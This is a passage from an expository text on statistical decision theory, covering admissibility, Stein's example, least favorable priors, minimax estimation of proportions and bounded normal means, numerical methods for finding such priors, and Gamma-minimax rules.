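Every Bayes rule is then admissible, and the Bayes rules form an essentially complete class. Duanmu and Roy's own theorem assumes only that the set of states is compact and that risks vary continuously with the state. Under these conditions, a rule is Bayes against some prior exactly when no other rule beats it by a fixed positive margin in every state. They call this property *extended admissibility*, and every admissible rule has it.

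### Without compactness

In a small problem adapted from one of Duanmu and Roy's examples, an admissible rule is not Bayes. A coin lands heads with probability $\theta$, which can be any number above 0 and up to 1. A statistician sees one toss and estimates $\theta$ under squared-error loss. The rule that always estimates 0 has risk $\theta^2$. Any rule that gives a positive estimate after tails does worse when $\theta$ is close enough to 0. If a rule gives 0 after tails and $b>0$ after heads, its risk exceeds $\theta^2$ by $\theta b(b-2\theta)$, which is positive when $\theta<b/2$. No rule therefore dominates "always 0", so it is admissible. But it is not Bayes against any prior, because the Bayes estimate is the posterior mean of $\theta$, which is always positive. If the statistician allowed $\theta=0$, the set of states would be compact and the rule would be Bayes against the prior that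 puts probability 1 on $\theta=0$.

Statisticians have relaxed the definition of a Bayes rule in several ways to cover such cases. One is to allow *limits of Bayes rules*. For example, if the prior puts all its probability on $\theta=1/n$, the Bayes estimate is $1/n$, which tends to 0 as $n$ grows. Wald proved that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule belongs to a suitable closure of the Bayes rules, and Lucien Le Cam extended the result in 1955. In a later version by Lawrence Brown, each admissible rule is a pointwise limit of Bayes rules whose priors put probability on only finitely many states. Brown's version requires positive densities and a strictly convex loss that grows without bound as the estimate does.

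Wald also introduced *extended Bayes* rules. A rule is extended Bayes if, for every $\varepsilon>0$, there is a prior under which its average risk is within $\varepsilon$ of the Bayes risk. "Always 0" is extended Bayes because, under the prior that puts all its mass on $\theta=1/n$, its average risk is $1/n^2$ and the Bayes risk is 0. The extended Bayes rules form an essentially complete class when the set of rules is compact and risk is lower semicontinuous in the rule, even if the set of states is not compact.

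Another option is an *improper prior*, a weighting whose total is infinite. With the weight $\theta^{-2}$, "always 0" is the only rule with finite average risk.

Limits of Bayes rules and extended Bayes rules can be inadmissible, however. Charles Stein gave a condition in 1955 that excludes the inadmissible ones. For every state $\theta$ and every $\varepsilon>0$, there must be a prior $\pi$ that gives $\theta$ positive probability and satisfies

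$$r(\pi,\delta)-r(\pi)\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\pi(\{\theta\}).$$

The rule's excess over the Bayes risk must therefore be small even compared with the probability of that one state. This condition implies admissibility. If another rule dominated $\delta$ and had a risk lower by $g$ in state $\theta$, its average risk would be lower by at least $g\,\pi(\{\theta\})$, which is impossible once $\varepsilon<g$. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, note that this direction needs no assumptions about the problem. The converse, that every admissible rule satisfies the condition, requires the set of rules to satisfy a form of compactness and certain related games to have a value.

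### When a minimax rule is admissible

If a problem has only one minimax rule, counting rules with identical risks as one, that rule is admissible, because any rule that dominated it would have no larger a maximum risk and would also be minimax. A minimax rule is also admissible if it is the only Bayes rule against a least favorable prior, or if it is Bayes against a least favorable prior that gives every state positive probability and there are finitely many states. The commuter's minimax rule meets the last condition, since the least favorable prior gives rain a probability of 4/7 and dry weather 3/7.

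Suppose there is also a third state, a burst water main that gives her a loss of 5 whatever she does. Every rule then has a maximum risk of 5, so every rule is minimax, including "carry if the reading is high". The least favorable prior puts all its weight on the burst main, and every rule is Bayes against it. A rule can therefore be both minimax and Bayes against the least favorable prior even if another rule does better in both rain and dry weather. Measuring losses as regret would solve the problem here, because every action would have zero regret when the main bursts.

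### Stein's example

A more surprising failure occurs in estimating a normal mean, one of the most common problems in statistics. Let $X$ be a $d$-dimensional normal vector with unknown mean $\theta$ and independent coordinates of variance 1, and let the loss be the squared distance between the estimate and $\theta$. The usual estimate is $X$ itself, the sample mean of a single observation. Its risk is $d$ for every $\theta$.

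To show that $X$ is minimax, take the prior $\mathcal N(0,k^2I_d)$, which makes the coordinates of $\theta$ independent with mean 0 and variance $k^2$. The Bayes rule and Bayes risk are

$$\delta_k(X)=\frac{k^2}{k^2+1}X,\qquad r(\pi_k)=\frac{d\,k^2}{k^2+1}.$$

The Bayes risk tends to $d$ as $k$ grows. No rule can have a maximum risk below any of these Bayes risks, so the minimax risk is $d$ and $X$ attains it.

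No single prior has a Bayes risk equal to the minimax risk $d$. If $\|\theta\|^2$ has a finite mean $m$ under a prior, the rule $cX$ has average risk $c^2d+(1-c)^2m$. The best choice of $c$ makes this $dm/(d+m)$, so the Bayes risk is less than $d$. The same is true when the mean is infinite, though the proof is longer. The problem therefore has no least favorable prior, only a sequence of priors whose Bayes risks approach $d$.

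In 1956 Stein proved that $X$ is inadmissible when $d\ge3$. He and Willard James published a simple estimator that dominates it in 1961. To derive it, pull the estimate toward the origin by $g(X)=cX/\|X\|^2$. The risk of $X-g(X)$ is

$$d-2\,\mathbb E_\theta[(X-\theta)\cdot g(X)]+\mathbb E_\theta\|g(X)\|^2.$$

Integrating by parts against the normal density turns the middle expectation into $\mathbb E_\theta[\nabla\cdot g(X)]=c(d-2)\,\mathbb E_\theta[1/\|X\|^2]$. The risk is therefore

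$$d-\big(2c(d-2)-c^2\big)\,\mathbb E_\theta\!\left[\frac{1}{\|X\|^2}\right],$$

and it is smallest when $c=d-2$. The resulting estimator has a risk below $d$ for every $\theta$. At $\theta=0$ its risk is 2, so in ten dimensions it cuts the risk from 10 to 2. The gain fades to nothing as $\theta$ moves away from the origin, so the supremum of the risk is still $d$ and the new estimator is also minimax. It isn't admissible either, because it reverses the sign of every coordinate when $X$ is close to the origin, and giving the estimate 0 in those cases does better.

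The sequence of normal priors does not distinguish between these estimators. Every minimax rule has average risk between $dk^2/(k^2+1)$ and $d$ under each prior, so all of them are extended Bayes.

The sequence still shows why the dimension matters. Colin Blyth's method for proving admissibility resembles Stein's 1955 condition, but when risks are continuous it uses a small ball of states instead of a single state. Under the normal priors, the excess risk of $X$ is $d/(k^2+1)$, and the probability of a fixed ball shrinks like $k^{-d}$, so their ratio grows like $k^{d-2}$. In one dimension the ratio tends to 0, which proves that $X$ is admissible. In three or more dimensions it grows without limit. In two dimensions it tends to a positive constant, so these priors do not settle the question, although Duanmu and Roy say that they do. The proof that $X$ is admissible in two dimensions needs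 other priors.

Admissibility is a weak requirement. For a three-dimensional mean, the rule that ignores the data and always estimates $(7,7,7)$ is admissible. It has zero risk when the true mean is $(7,7,7)$, and any rule with zero risk at that mean must also always estimate $(7,7,7)$.

### Infinitesimal priors

More recent work restores an exact correspondence between admissible and Bayes rules by allowing more kinds of prior. Nonstandard analysis extends the real numbers with infinite numbers and *infinitesimals*, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Duanmu and colleagues prove that, if the set of rules is convex, a rule is admissible exactly when it is Bayes, among ordinary rules, against a prior that gives every ordinary state a positive and possibly infinitesimal probability. The theorem needs neither compactness nor continuity. The proof encloses all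 the ordinary states in a "hyperfinite" set, which is infinite, but the logical rules for finite sets still apply to it. It then applies the theorem for finitely many states.

In the disc example, such a prior gives the second state an infinitesimal probability $\eta$, so the point $(0,1)$ has average risk $\eta$. Any other point with ordinary real coordinates has a positive real first coordinate $x$, so its average risk is at least $(1-\eta)x$, which is larger than $\eta$. In the problem with the burst main, giving rain and dry weather infinitesimal probabilities would rule out "carry if the reading is high" while keeping the probability of a burst main infinitesimally close to 1.

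With an infinite $k$, the normal prior makes the excess risk of $X$ infinitesimal whatever the dimension, so $X$ is Bayes up to an infinitesimal. Duanmu and Roy prove that a rule is Bayes in this weaker sense, for some prior, exactly when it is extended admissible. In three or more dimensions, $X$ is extended admissible but not admissible, so no prior that gives every ordinary state positive probability can make it exactly Bayes among ordinary rules.

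Duanmu and colleagues also used the stronger theorem to study a practical estimator, the Graybill–Deal estimator. It combines two samples with the same unknown mean but different unknown variances, giving more weight to the sample that appears less variable. Using a prior with an infinitesimal scale, they showed that the estimator is admissible within a class of unbiased estimators. Whether it is admissible among all estimators was still an open question when they wrote.

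In a companion result, Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2022) prove in *Statistical Minimax Theorems via Nonstandard Analysis* that max-min equals min-max in every statistical decision problem if Nature can use nonstandard priors and the decision maker keeps to ordinary rules. In the larger number game, for instance, Nature can name an infinite integer, so any ordinary lottery over integers loses with probability infinitesimally close to 1. Max-min and min-max are then both 1. The gap between them would return if the decision maker could name infinite integers too, so the equality depends on giving new moves to only one player.

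### Other standards of admissibility

All these theorems define admissibility by comparing risks. Polson and Zantedeschi find that a guarantee of this kind does not carry over to other standards for predictions. They start with a forecaster who predicts coin tosses and whose loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. One obvious forecast is the share of heads so far. It is self-consistent, because if future tosses followed the forecasts, the expected next forecast would always equal the current one. But after three tails in three tosses it gives heads a probability of 0, so its risk is infinite whenever heads is possible. Adding half a head and half a tail to the counts gives 1/8 instead. This second forecast is Bayes against a particular prior and has finite risk for every chance of heads strictly between 0 and 1, so it dominates the first.

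The paper then compares admissibility in Wald's sense with three other standards:

- A running test of a hypothesis should control false alarms whenever the user stops, and no other such test should accumulate more evidence.
- A prediction set should contain the next outcome with a stated probability and be as short as possible on average.
- A strategy for repeated decisions should have an average risk that approaches what someone who knew the true state could attain.

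For every ordered pair of standards, Polson and Zantedeschi construct a system that meets the first but fails the second. They acknowledge that this may look true by definition, since the standards apply to different kinds of object. To make the comparison fairer, they use the same coin-tossing experiment throughout and require each system to use both relevant parts.

Only Wald's notion of admissibility comes with a supporting prior. For a test of a single distribution, the proof of optimality is instead a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. For prediction sets it is a ranking argument, and for repeated decisions it is an argument about long-run averages. Polson and Zantedeschi suggest choosing the procedure with the smallest Bayesian average risk among those that meet a given standard, but the user must then choose the prior explicitly.

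## Finding least favorable priors in estimation, from 1950

Wald's theorems guarantee that a supporting prior exists in many problems, but they do not identify it. Hodges and Lehmann (1950), in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation*, derived explicit minimax estimates for several problems with squared-error loss. They also showed that a statistician can ignore randomized estimates when the loss is convex in the estimate, because replacing a randomized estimate with its average never raises the expected loss.

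### Guess a prior, then check it

To use their method, a statistician guesses a prior $\pi$, computes its Bayes rule $\delta_\pi$ and checks the rule's risk in every state. If the largest risk equals the average risk under $\pi$, the two form a saddle point, so the rule is minimax and the prior is least favorable. Hoff (2013) notes in *Minimax estimation* that this condition is very restrictive, because the prior must put all its probability on states where the risk is largest. The easiest way to meet it is to find a Bayes rule that is also an *equalizer rule*, meaning its risk is the same in every state.

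The check needs both conditions. An equalizer that isn't Bayes can waste data, for example by applying a constant-risk estimate to the first ten of a hundred coin tosses and ignoring the rest. Constant risk on only the states that the prior allows is not enough either. If the prior puts all its probability on a fair coin, the Bayes rule always estimates 1/2. Its risk is 0 if the coin is fair, but 1/4 if the coin always lands heads.

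### The bias of a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability $\theta$, and a statistician estimates $\theta$ from the number of heads $X$ in $n$ tosses. The usual estimate, $X/n$, has risk $\theta(1-\theta)/n$, which is largest at $\theta=1/2$, so one might guess that the least favorable prior favors values near 1/2.

The Beta$(a,b)$ priors, with density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$, make the algebra easy. The Bayes estimate is $(X+a)/(n+a+b)$, as if the statistician had already seen $a$ heads and $b$ tails. Its risk is its variance plus its squared bias:

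$$R(\theta,\delta_{a,b})=\frac{n\theta(1-\theta)+\big(a-(a+b)\theta\big)^2}{(n+a+b)^2}.$$

In the numerator, the coefficient of $\theta^2$ is $(a+b)^2-n$ and that of $\theta$ is $n-2a(a+b)$. Both are zero when $a=b=\sqrt n/2$, which gives

$$\delta^*(X)=\frac{X+\sqrt n/2}{n+\sqrt n},\qquad R(\theta,\delta^*)=\frac{n/4}{(n+\sqrt n)^2}=\frac{1}{4(1+\sqrt n)^2}.$$

This rule is Bayes and has constant risk, so it is minimax, and Beta$(\sqrt n/2,\sqrt n/2)$ is least favorable.

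With 100 tosses, the minimax estimate is $(X+5)/110$, and its risk is about 0.00207 for every $\theta$. The risk of $X/100$ is 0.0025 for a fair coin, but it is below 0.00207 when $\theta$ is less than about 0.29 or more than about 0.71, and at $\theta=0.1$ it is 0.0009. Compared with $X/100$, the minimax estimate cuts the worst-case risk by 17% but more than doubles the risk at $\theta=0.1$.

The minimax rule becomes less attractive as the sample grows. With 10,000 tosses, its worst-case risk is only 2% lower than that of $X/n$, and $X/n$ does better unless $\theta$ is between about 0.43 and 0.57. Kempthorne notes that the ratio of the minimax rule's risk to that of $X/n$ tends to 1 for a fair coin and to a number above 1 for any other coin. The limit is $1/(4\theta(1-\theta))$, or about 2.8 at $\theta=0.1$.

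Hoff shows that the same estimator, with the sample total in place of $X$, is minimax for the mean of any quantity between 0 and 1. For a given mean $\theta$, the variance is largest, at $\theta(1-\theta)$, when the quantity takes only the values 0 and 1. The estimator's risk is therefore highest for such binary data, and a least favorable prior can assign zero probability to all other distributions.

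### How the prior depends on the sample size and the loss

The standard deviation of the least favorable Beta prior is $1/(2\sqrt{1+\sqrt n})$, so the prior tightens around 1/2 as the planned sample grows:

| Tosses | Least favorable Beta prior | Standard deviation | Minimax risk | Largest risk of $X/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.35 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.29 | 0.0278 | 0.0625 |
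| 100 | Beta(5, 5) | 0.15 | 0.00207 | 0.0025 |
| 10,000 | Beta(50, 50) | 0.05 | 0.0000245 | 0.000025 |

For one toss, the density is highest near 0 and 1. For four tosses it is uniform, and for larger samples it has a single peak at 1/2.

The estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed fraction of heads, $w\cdot\tfrac12+(1-w)X/n$. If the coin never lands heads, the estimate has no variance and its risk is the squared bias, $w^2/4$. If the coin is fair, the estimate has no bias and its risk is the variance, $(1-w)^2/(4n)$. These risks are equal when $w=1/(1+\sqrt n)$. Under a fixed prior, $w$ would fall roughly like $1/n$, so for it to fall only like $1/\sqrt n$, the prior has to become more concentrated as $n$ grows. This prior is hard to read as a belief about the coin because it depends on the planned sample size, which carries no information about the coin.

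Nor is the prior unique. After $x$ heads, the Bayes estimate is

$$\frac{\int\theta^{x+1}(1-\theta)^{n-x}\,d\pi(\theta)}{\int\theta^{x}(1-\theta)^{n-x}\,d\pi(\theta)},$$

which depends only on the first $n+1$ moments of $\pi$. Any prior that shares those moments with the Beta prior is also least favorable. With one toss, for instance, a prior that gives probability 1/2 to each of $\theta\approx0.15$ and $\theta\approx0.85$ has the same mean and variance as Beta(0.5, 0.5). Both priors lead to an estimate of 1/4 after tails and 3/4 after heads, although the Beta prior has its highest density near 0 and 1 and the other rules those values out.

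Dividing the squared-error loss by $\theta(1-\theta)$ makes errors count for more when the coin is heavily biased. Under this loss, $X/n$ has constant risk $1/n$ and is Bayes against the uniform prior, so it is minimax and the uniform prior is least favorable for every sample size $n$.

Under absolute error, $|\theta-a|$, the minimax rule no longer has constant risk. Benko, Coroian and colleagues (2016), in *Probability, Minimax Approximation and Nash-Equilibrium*, proved that its risk has equally high peaks. One lies between each pair of neighboring estimates, one below the lowest and one above the highest. A least favorable prior can put probability only on the values of $\theta$ at these peaks. For five tosses, the rule's largest expected absolute error is 0.131, compared with 0.1545 for the rule that is minimax under squared error.

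### Comparing two proportions

Constant risk on part of the state space can be enough. Suppose a statistician sees $X$ successes among $n$ people in one group and $Y$ among $n$ in another, and wants to estimate the difference between the success probabilities, $\theta_y-\theta_x$. Subtracting the two minimax estimates does not give a minimax rule. Hoff looks instead for a rule of the form $c(Y-X)$. No positive $c$ makes its risk constant everywhere, but with

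$$c=\frac1n\cdot\frac{\sqrt{2n}}{\sqrt{2n}+1}$$

the risk is $c^2n\,(s-s^2/2)$, where $s=\theta_x+\theta_y$. This depends only on the sum of the two probabilities and is largest when $s=1$.

A least favorable prior must therefore put all its probability on pairs that sum to 1. For such pairs, a failure in the first group is as informative as a success in the second, so the problem reduces to one coin tossed $2n$ times. By the coin result, the prior draws $\theta_y$ from Beta$(\sqrt{n/2},\sqrt{n/2})$ and sets $\theta_x=1-\theta_y$. With 50 people in each group, the rule shrinks the observed difference by one eleventh, and the worst-case risk falls from 0.01 to about 0.0083.

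The least favorable prior makes the two success rates sum to 1, which few people comparing two treatments would believe. But the minimax rule is also Bayes against a more ordinary prior. With 50 people per group, independent Beta(2.5, 2.5) priors give estimates of $(Y+2.5)/55$ and $(X+2.5)/55$, and their difference is exactly the minimax rule. A minimax rule can therefore be Bayes against a prior that is not least favorable, since these independent priors put probability on pairs of rates that don't sum to 1, where the rule's risk is lower.

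### Sequences of priors

When no prior is least favorable, a sequence of priors can take its place, as the widening normal priors did in Stein's example. A rule is minimax if the Bayes risks of some sequence of priors approach the rule's largest risk. The same normal priors show that the mean of $n$ normal observations with known variance $\sigma^2$ is minimax, with risk $\sigma^2/n$. If $\sigma^2/n=1$, a normal prior with standard deviation 10 already has a Bayes risk of 0.99.

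The result extends to data that are not normal. If the statistician knows only that the variance is at most $M$, the risk of the sample mean is at most $M/n$, and the minimax risk is already $M/n$ when the data are normal with variance $M$. Kempthorne's sequence of priors therefore puts all its probability on normal distributions with variance $M$ and spreads their means ever more widely.

If the variance is unbounded, every estimator has infinite maximum risk, so every estimator is minimax and the criterion cannot be used to choose between them. Hoff calls bounding the variance a "not-entirely satisfying solution", although the choice of bound does not affect the estimator. He prefers to divide the loss by $\sigma^2$.

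### A normal mean with known bounds

Bounds on the mean bring the least favorable prior back. Let $X\sim\mathcal N(\theta,1)$ with $\theta$ between $-m$ and $m$. Casella and Strawderman (1981), in *Estimating a Bounded Normal Mean*, proved that when $m$ is small, the Bayes rule against a two-point prior is the only minimax rule. The prior gives probability 1/2 to each end of the interval. An observation $x$ multiplies the odds of $m$ against $-m$ by $e^{2mx}$, so the posterior mean is

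$$m\,\frac{e^{mx}-e^{-mx}}{e^{mx}+e^{-mx}}=m\tanh(mx).$$

According to *Comparisons of Estimators of a Bounded Normal Mean under SEL*, the two-point prior on $-m$ and $m$ is least favorable for $m$ up to about 1.0567. The two ends have equal risk by symmetry, so we only need to check whether any $\theta$ between them has a higher risk. At $m\approx1.0567$, the risk at 0 rises to equal the risk at the ends. For larger $m$, the prior must put some probability inside the interval, and Casella and Strawderman found conditions under which a three-point prior on $-m$, 0 and $m$ is enough.

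For $m=1$, the minimax estimate is $\tanh(X)$, and its largest risk is about 0.45. The best linear estimate, $X/2$, has a largest risk of 0.5, and the minimax risk without bounds is 1. When $X=0$, the minimax estimate is 0 because it averages two equally likely extremes, although the prior gives 0 itself no probability.

For every $m$, the least favorable prior puts all its probability on finitely many points. The Bayes estimate always lies between $-m$ and $m$, so its risk is an analytic (very smooth) function of $\theta$. Such a function either reaches its maximum over the interval at finitely many points or is constant on the whole line. The risk can't be constant, because it grows without limit as $\theta$ goes to infinity while the estimate stays bounded. The prior puts probability only on the points in the interval where the risk is largest, so there are finitely many of them. *Estimation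 of Bounded Normal Mean* (2019) proves this differently, using the fact that smoothing a function with a normal density never increases its number of sign changes.

As $m$ grows, the points increase in number and fill the interval. Peter Bickel showed in 1981 that the priors, rescaled to the interval from −1 to 1, approach the density $\cos^2(\pi x/2)$.

### Computing a least favorable prior

Beyond the smallest intervals, there is no general formula for the points and their probabilities, so statisticians compute them numerically. The Bayes risk $r(\pi)$ is the minimum, over decision rules, of average risks that are linear in $\pi$, so it is concave in the prior and any local maximum is a global maximum. Statisticians can search for this maximum by shifting probability toward states where the current Bayes rule has high risk.

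When there are finitely many states, a standard solver can find a least favorable prior. *Sharp Minimax Theory for Randomized Experiments* (2026) reduces a problem about experiments on $n$ units to one whose states are triples of whole numbers $(p,q,r)$. The data are $p$ plus the number of heads in $r$ fair coin tosses, and the quantity to estimate is $(p-q)/n$. Solving the dual of a finite convex program gives a least favorable prior, and the posterior means under that prior form the minimax estimate.

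Other methods simulate repeated play of the statistical game. In *Learning Minimax Estimators via Online Learning* (2020), Nature chooses a prior $\pi_t$ in round $t$ and the statistician replies with the Bayes rule $\delta_t$ for that prior. The algorithm adds a random term to the total past risk in each state, and $\pi_t$ is the distribution of the state with the highest sum. Without the random term, Nature would pick the worst state so far, and a statistician who knows the state can estimate it without error.

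Suppose that after $T$ rounds, no fixed state would have raised the statistician's average risk by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $\bar\pi$ be the average of the priors. Then

$$\max_\theta\frac1T\sum_t R(\theta,\delta_t)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_t r(\pi_t)+\varepsilon\;\le\; r(\bar\pi)+\varepsilon,$$

where the second step uses concavity. The left side is the worst-case risk of picking one of the $T$ rules at random, so it is at least the minimax risk. Since $r(\bar\pi)$ is at most the minimax risk, the random rule is within $\varepsilon$ of minimax and $\bar\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of least favorable. With convex loss, the statistician can average the $T$ estimates instead of picking one.

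The paper proves that $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. The result requires a compact set of states, risks that do not change too abruptly, and accurate subroutines for finding Bayes rules and worst-case states. Those subroutines can take a lot of computation, though symmetry often reduces it. One target problem was estimating a $d$-dimensional normal mean with a known bound on its length, for which no one knew the exact minimax rule once the bound reached $1.16\sqrt d$.

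Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, reverse the roles. Their statistician chooses at random from a menu of $I$ rules whose risks lie between 0 and $M$. In each round, the algorithm finds the state where the current mixture does worst, then multiplies each rule's weight by $\exp(-\eta\times\text{its risk in that state})$, where $\eta$ is a step size. After

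$$T=\left\lceil \frac{2M^2\ln I}{\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil$$

rounds, the average mixture is guaranteed to be within $\varepsilon$ of minimax among all mixtures of the menu. For ten rules, $M=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is 46,052 rounds. A menu of a hundred rules only doubles the number. By the argument above with the players exchanged, the worst-case states found along the way form an approximately least favorable prior for that menu. Exact minimax solutions are NP-hard to find in general, which is one reason to settle for approximate ones. Even here, the algorithm needs a way to find the worst state in each round.

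In *Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent*, Montiel Olea and Zubova (2026) update the prior itself, starting with equal weights on a grid of possible means. In each round they compute the Bayes rule for the current prior, simulate one observation from each grid point $\theta_i$, and multiply that point's weight by $\exp(\eta\times\text{the squared error})$. Points where the rule has larger errors tend to gain weight. The output is the average of the priors from all rounds.

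For $m=1$, Montiel Olea and Zubova's formulas require 141 grid points and about 63,000 rounds, which take around 3 seconds. For $m=3$, they require 1,301 points and 2.3 million rounds, which take about 2 hours. The advance guarantee is loose. At $m=1$, it guarantees only that, with 95% probability, the Bayes risk will be within about 0.18 of a maximum of 0.45. But the output is easy to check, because the Bayes risk of the computed prior is a lower bound on the minimax risk and the largest risk of its Bayes rule is an upper bound. In simulations, Montiel Olea and Zubova found that the gap between these bounds was much smaller than their target error.

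They compared the computed rules with the best linear rule, $m^2X/(1+m^2)$, which no estimator can improve on by more than 20% in worst-case risk. For $m$ between 1 and 4, the computed rules improved on it by about 6% to 18%, with the largest improvement at $m=1.6$. They also proved that the computed priors converge to the true least favorable prior, which is unique in this problem, and that their Bayes rules converge to the minimax rule.

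Economists can use these rules to combine an unbiased but noisy estimate with a more precise one whose bias has a known bound. The difference between the two estimates, suitably scaled, is a normally distributed observation of the bias. In an application to tax changes with 230 quarters of data, Montiel Olea and Zubova's bound corresponds to $m\approx1.5$, near the value where the computed rule gains most.

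### When no independent prior is least favorable

A computer search often covers only a restricted set of priors, such as those under which separate unknowns are independent. This restriction can exclude every least favorable prior, as in the earlier comparison of two proportions. Tao (2026), in *The minimax value of outcome feedback in budget-constrained adaptive sampling*, gives an example in which the minimax rule is not Bayes against any independent prior.

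In Tao's problem, a surveyor estimates the proportion $p$ of people who would answer yes. She can reach them through several channels, each with an unknown response rate, and failed contacts also use up her budget. Suppose the channels have equal costs and she knows the response rates but not which channel has which. Then a least favorable prior treats $p$ and the matching of rates to channels as independent, with a symmetric Beta prior on $p$ and equal probability on each possible matching.

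Tao then makes the costs unequal. A contact costs 1 through the cheap channel and 2 through the expensive one, and the budget is 5. One channel gets a response 1,999 times in 2,000 and the other once in 2,000, but the surveyor doesn't know which. The surveyor's minimax rule starts with one contact through each channel. If only the cheap one gets a response, she spends the remaining 2 units on two more cheap contacts with probability 0.65 and on a second expensive contact with probability 0.35. In every other case she makes a second expensive contact. With suitable estimates, the risk is about 0.0429 for every $p$, whichever channel is the responsive one.

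The least favorable prior has ten points, which pair each of the two arrangements with five values of $p$ (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1). The weights on these values differ between the arrangements. The arrangement in which the cheap channel works has a probability of about 1.6 in ten million.

No independent prior will work, as a comparison of two surveys shows. Each survey produces a single answer, "no". In the first, the answer came through the expensive channel, and then one contact failed in each channel. In the second, the answer came through the cheap channel, and both expensive contacts failed. Under an independent prior, the channel that responded carries no information about $p$, so the Bayes estimate must be the same in both surveys, but the minimax estimates differ by more than 0.01.

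Assuming independence may make little practical difference in this example. Tao proves that the Bayes risk of every independent prior falls short of the minimax risk by at least $4\times10^{-17}$. A shortfall that small would be unnoticeable in practice, but the actual shortfall could be larger.

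## Minimax over a restricted set of priors, from 1951

Many least favorable priors are hard to believe. The one for comparing two proportions, for instance, makes the success rates sum to exactly 1. A statistician who takes the worst case over all priors has to guard against such priors even if she knows enough to rule them out. In 1951 Herbert Robbins proposed taking the worst case only over priors that fit what she knows. I. J. Good defended a similar idea in 1952. According to Chamberlain's *Econometric Applications of Maxmin Expected Utility* (2000), Good argued that a minimax solution is reasonable provided that the statistician considers only reasonable subjective priors.

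### Between one prior and all priors

Let $\Gamma$ now stand for a set of priors. A *Gamma-minimax rule* makes the largest average risk over that set as small as possible:

$$\delta_\Gamma\in\arg\min_\delta\,\max_{\pi\in\Gamma} r(\pi,\delta).$$

If $\Gamma$ contains a single prior, the rule is a Bayes rule for that prior. If $\Gamma$ contains every prior, the largest average risk is the largest risk, and the rule is minimax in the ordinary sense. Adding priors to $\Gamma$ can raise the worst-case average risk but never lower it.

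The proof of the saddle-point theorem compares $\pi^*$ only with the priors available to Nature, so it still holds when Nature is restricted to $\Gamma$. A Gamma-minimax rule that is part of a saddle point is therefore Bayes against the least favorable prior in $\Gamma$. With finitely many states and finite risks, Sion's theorem guarantees that the max-min and min-max values are equal whenever $\Gamma$ is closed and convex. Convexity can be assumed without loss of generality, because adding mixtures of priors to $\Gamma$ leaves the worst-case average risk of every rule unchanged.

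Unlike an ordinary minimax rule, a Gamma-minimax rule can have a risk above the value of the game in some states, because $\Gamma$ may not include priors that put all their weight on those states.

Adusumilli (2026), in *You've Got to Be Efficient*, still allows every prior, but also lets the link between the state and the data (the likelihood) differ from the assumed one by a limited Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best rule is then an ordinary minimax rule for a modified loss that penalizes large losses exponentially, so the problem is still a search for a least favorable prior. In large samples, the best rules for estimation and for choosing a treatment are the same as if the assumed likelihood were correct.

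### A cap on the second moment

Suppose $X\sim\mathcal N(\theta,1)$ and the loss is squared error. The statistician will not put a bound on $\theta$, but she is willing to assume that $\theta^2$ is at most $\tau^2$ on average:

$$\Gamma=\{\pi:\ \mathbb E_\pi[\theta^2]\le\tau^2\}.$$

The linear rule $cX$ has risk $c^2+(1-c)^2\theta^2$. Its average risk under any prior in $\Gamma$ is therefore at most $c^2+(1-c)^2\tau^2$, with equality when the prior's second moment equals $\tau^2$. The prior $\mathcal N(0,\tau^2)$ meets this condition, and the Bayes rule against it is $cX$ with $c=\tau^2/(1+\tau^2)$. Both saddle-point inequalities hold, so this rule is Gamma-minimax, the normal prior is least favorable in $\Gamma$, and the value is $\tau^2/(1+\tau^2)$. No prior was least favorable when the mean was unrestricted, but bounding the second moment is enough for one to exist.

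For $\tau=1$ the rule is $X/2$ and the value is 0.5. If the statistician knows that $\theta$ lies between −1 and 1, $\tanh(X)$ does slightly better, with a largest risk of about 0.45. The cap gives a weaker guarantee because it allows every prior on that interval and others as well. The guarantee also bounds only the risk averaged over the prior. At a fixed $\theta$, the risk of $X/2$ is $(1+\theta^2)/4$, which grows without limit and exceeds the risk of $X$ once $|\theta|$ is more than about 1.73.

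Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic (2022), in *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors*, use a different restriction to remove noise from signals. They split a signal into components called wavelet coefficients, most of which are close to zero in typical applications. Their priors put a fixed probability $\epsilon$ on exactly zero and spread the rest over the interval from $-m$ to $m$ in any way that adds no further lump at zero. If $m$ is not too large, the least favorable prior puts the rest on the two ends, half on each. For an observed coefficient $d$, the Gamma-minimax estimate is

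$$\frac{m\sinh(md)}{\cosh(md)+\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}\,e^{m^2/2}}.$$

With $m=2$ and $\epsilon=0.9$, the rule turns an observation of 1 into an estimate of about 0.10, and an observation of 3 into about 1.50. Because the prior must put 90% of its weight at zero, the rule can prioritize low risk there. The three-point prior is least favorable up to $m\approx2.70$ when $\epsilon=0.9$, whereas with $\epsilon=0$ it becomes Casella and Strawderman's two-point prior, which is least favorable only up to $m\approx1.057$.

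### Computing Gamma-minimax rules

Chamberlain's method applies when the decision maker can list finitely many candidate distributions $Q_1,\dots,Q_J$, each describing both the data and whatever determines the loss. For example, the candidates might combine one statistical model with $J$ different priors. The method allows any mixture of them, with weights $w_1,\dots,w_J$. The Bayes risk is a concave function of the weights, so a standard optimizer can find the weights that maximize it, and these give the least favorable mixture.

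Chamberlain confirms the answer by checking, as for a guessed prior, that the Bayes rule's risk is largest at every candidate with positive weight.

Suppose one forecaster tells the commuter with the barometer that the chance of rain is 0.2, and another says 0.5. The Bayes risk rises with the chance of rain between these two numbers, so the program gives the second forecast all the weight. The best rule is to carry the umbrella if the reading is low. Its average loss is 0.4 under the second forecast and 0.28 under the first, which satisfies the condition. If the second forecaster says 0.8 instead, the program gives that forecast a weight of 13/21, and the mixture has a 4/7 chance of rain. This was also the least favorable prior when the commuter allowed every prior, so the restriction doesn't change her rule.

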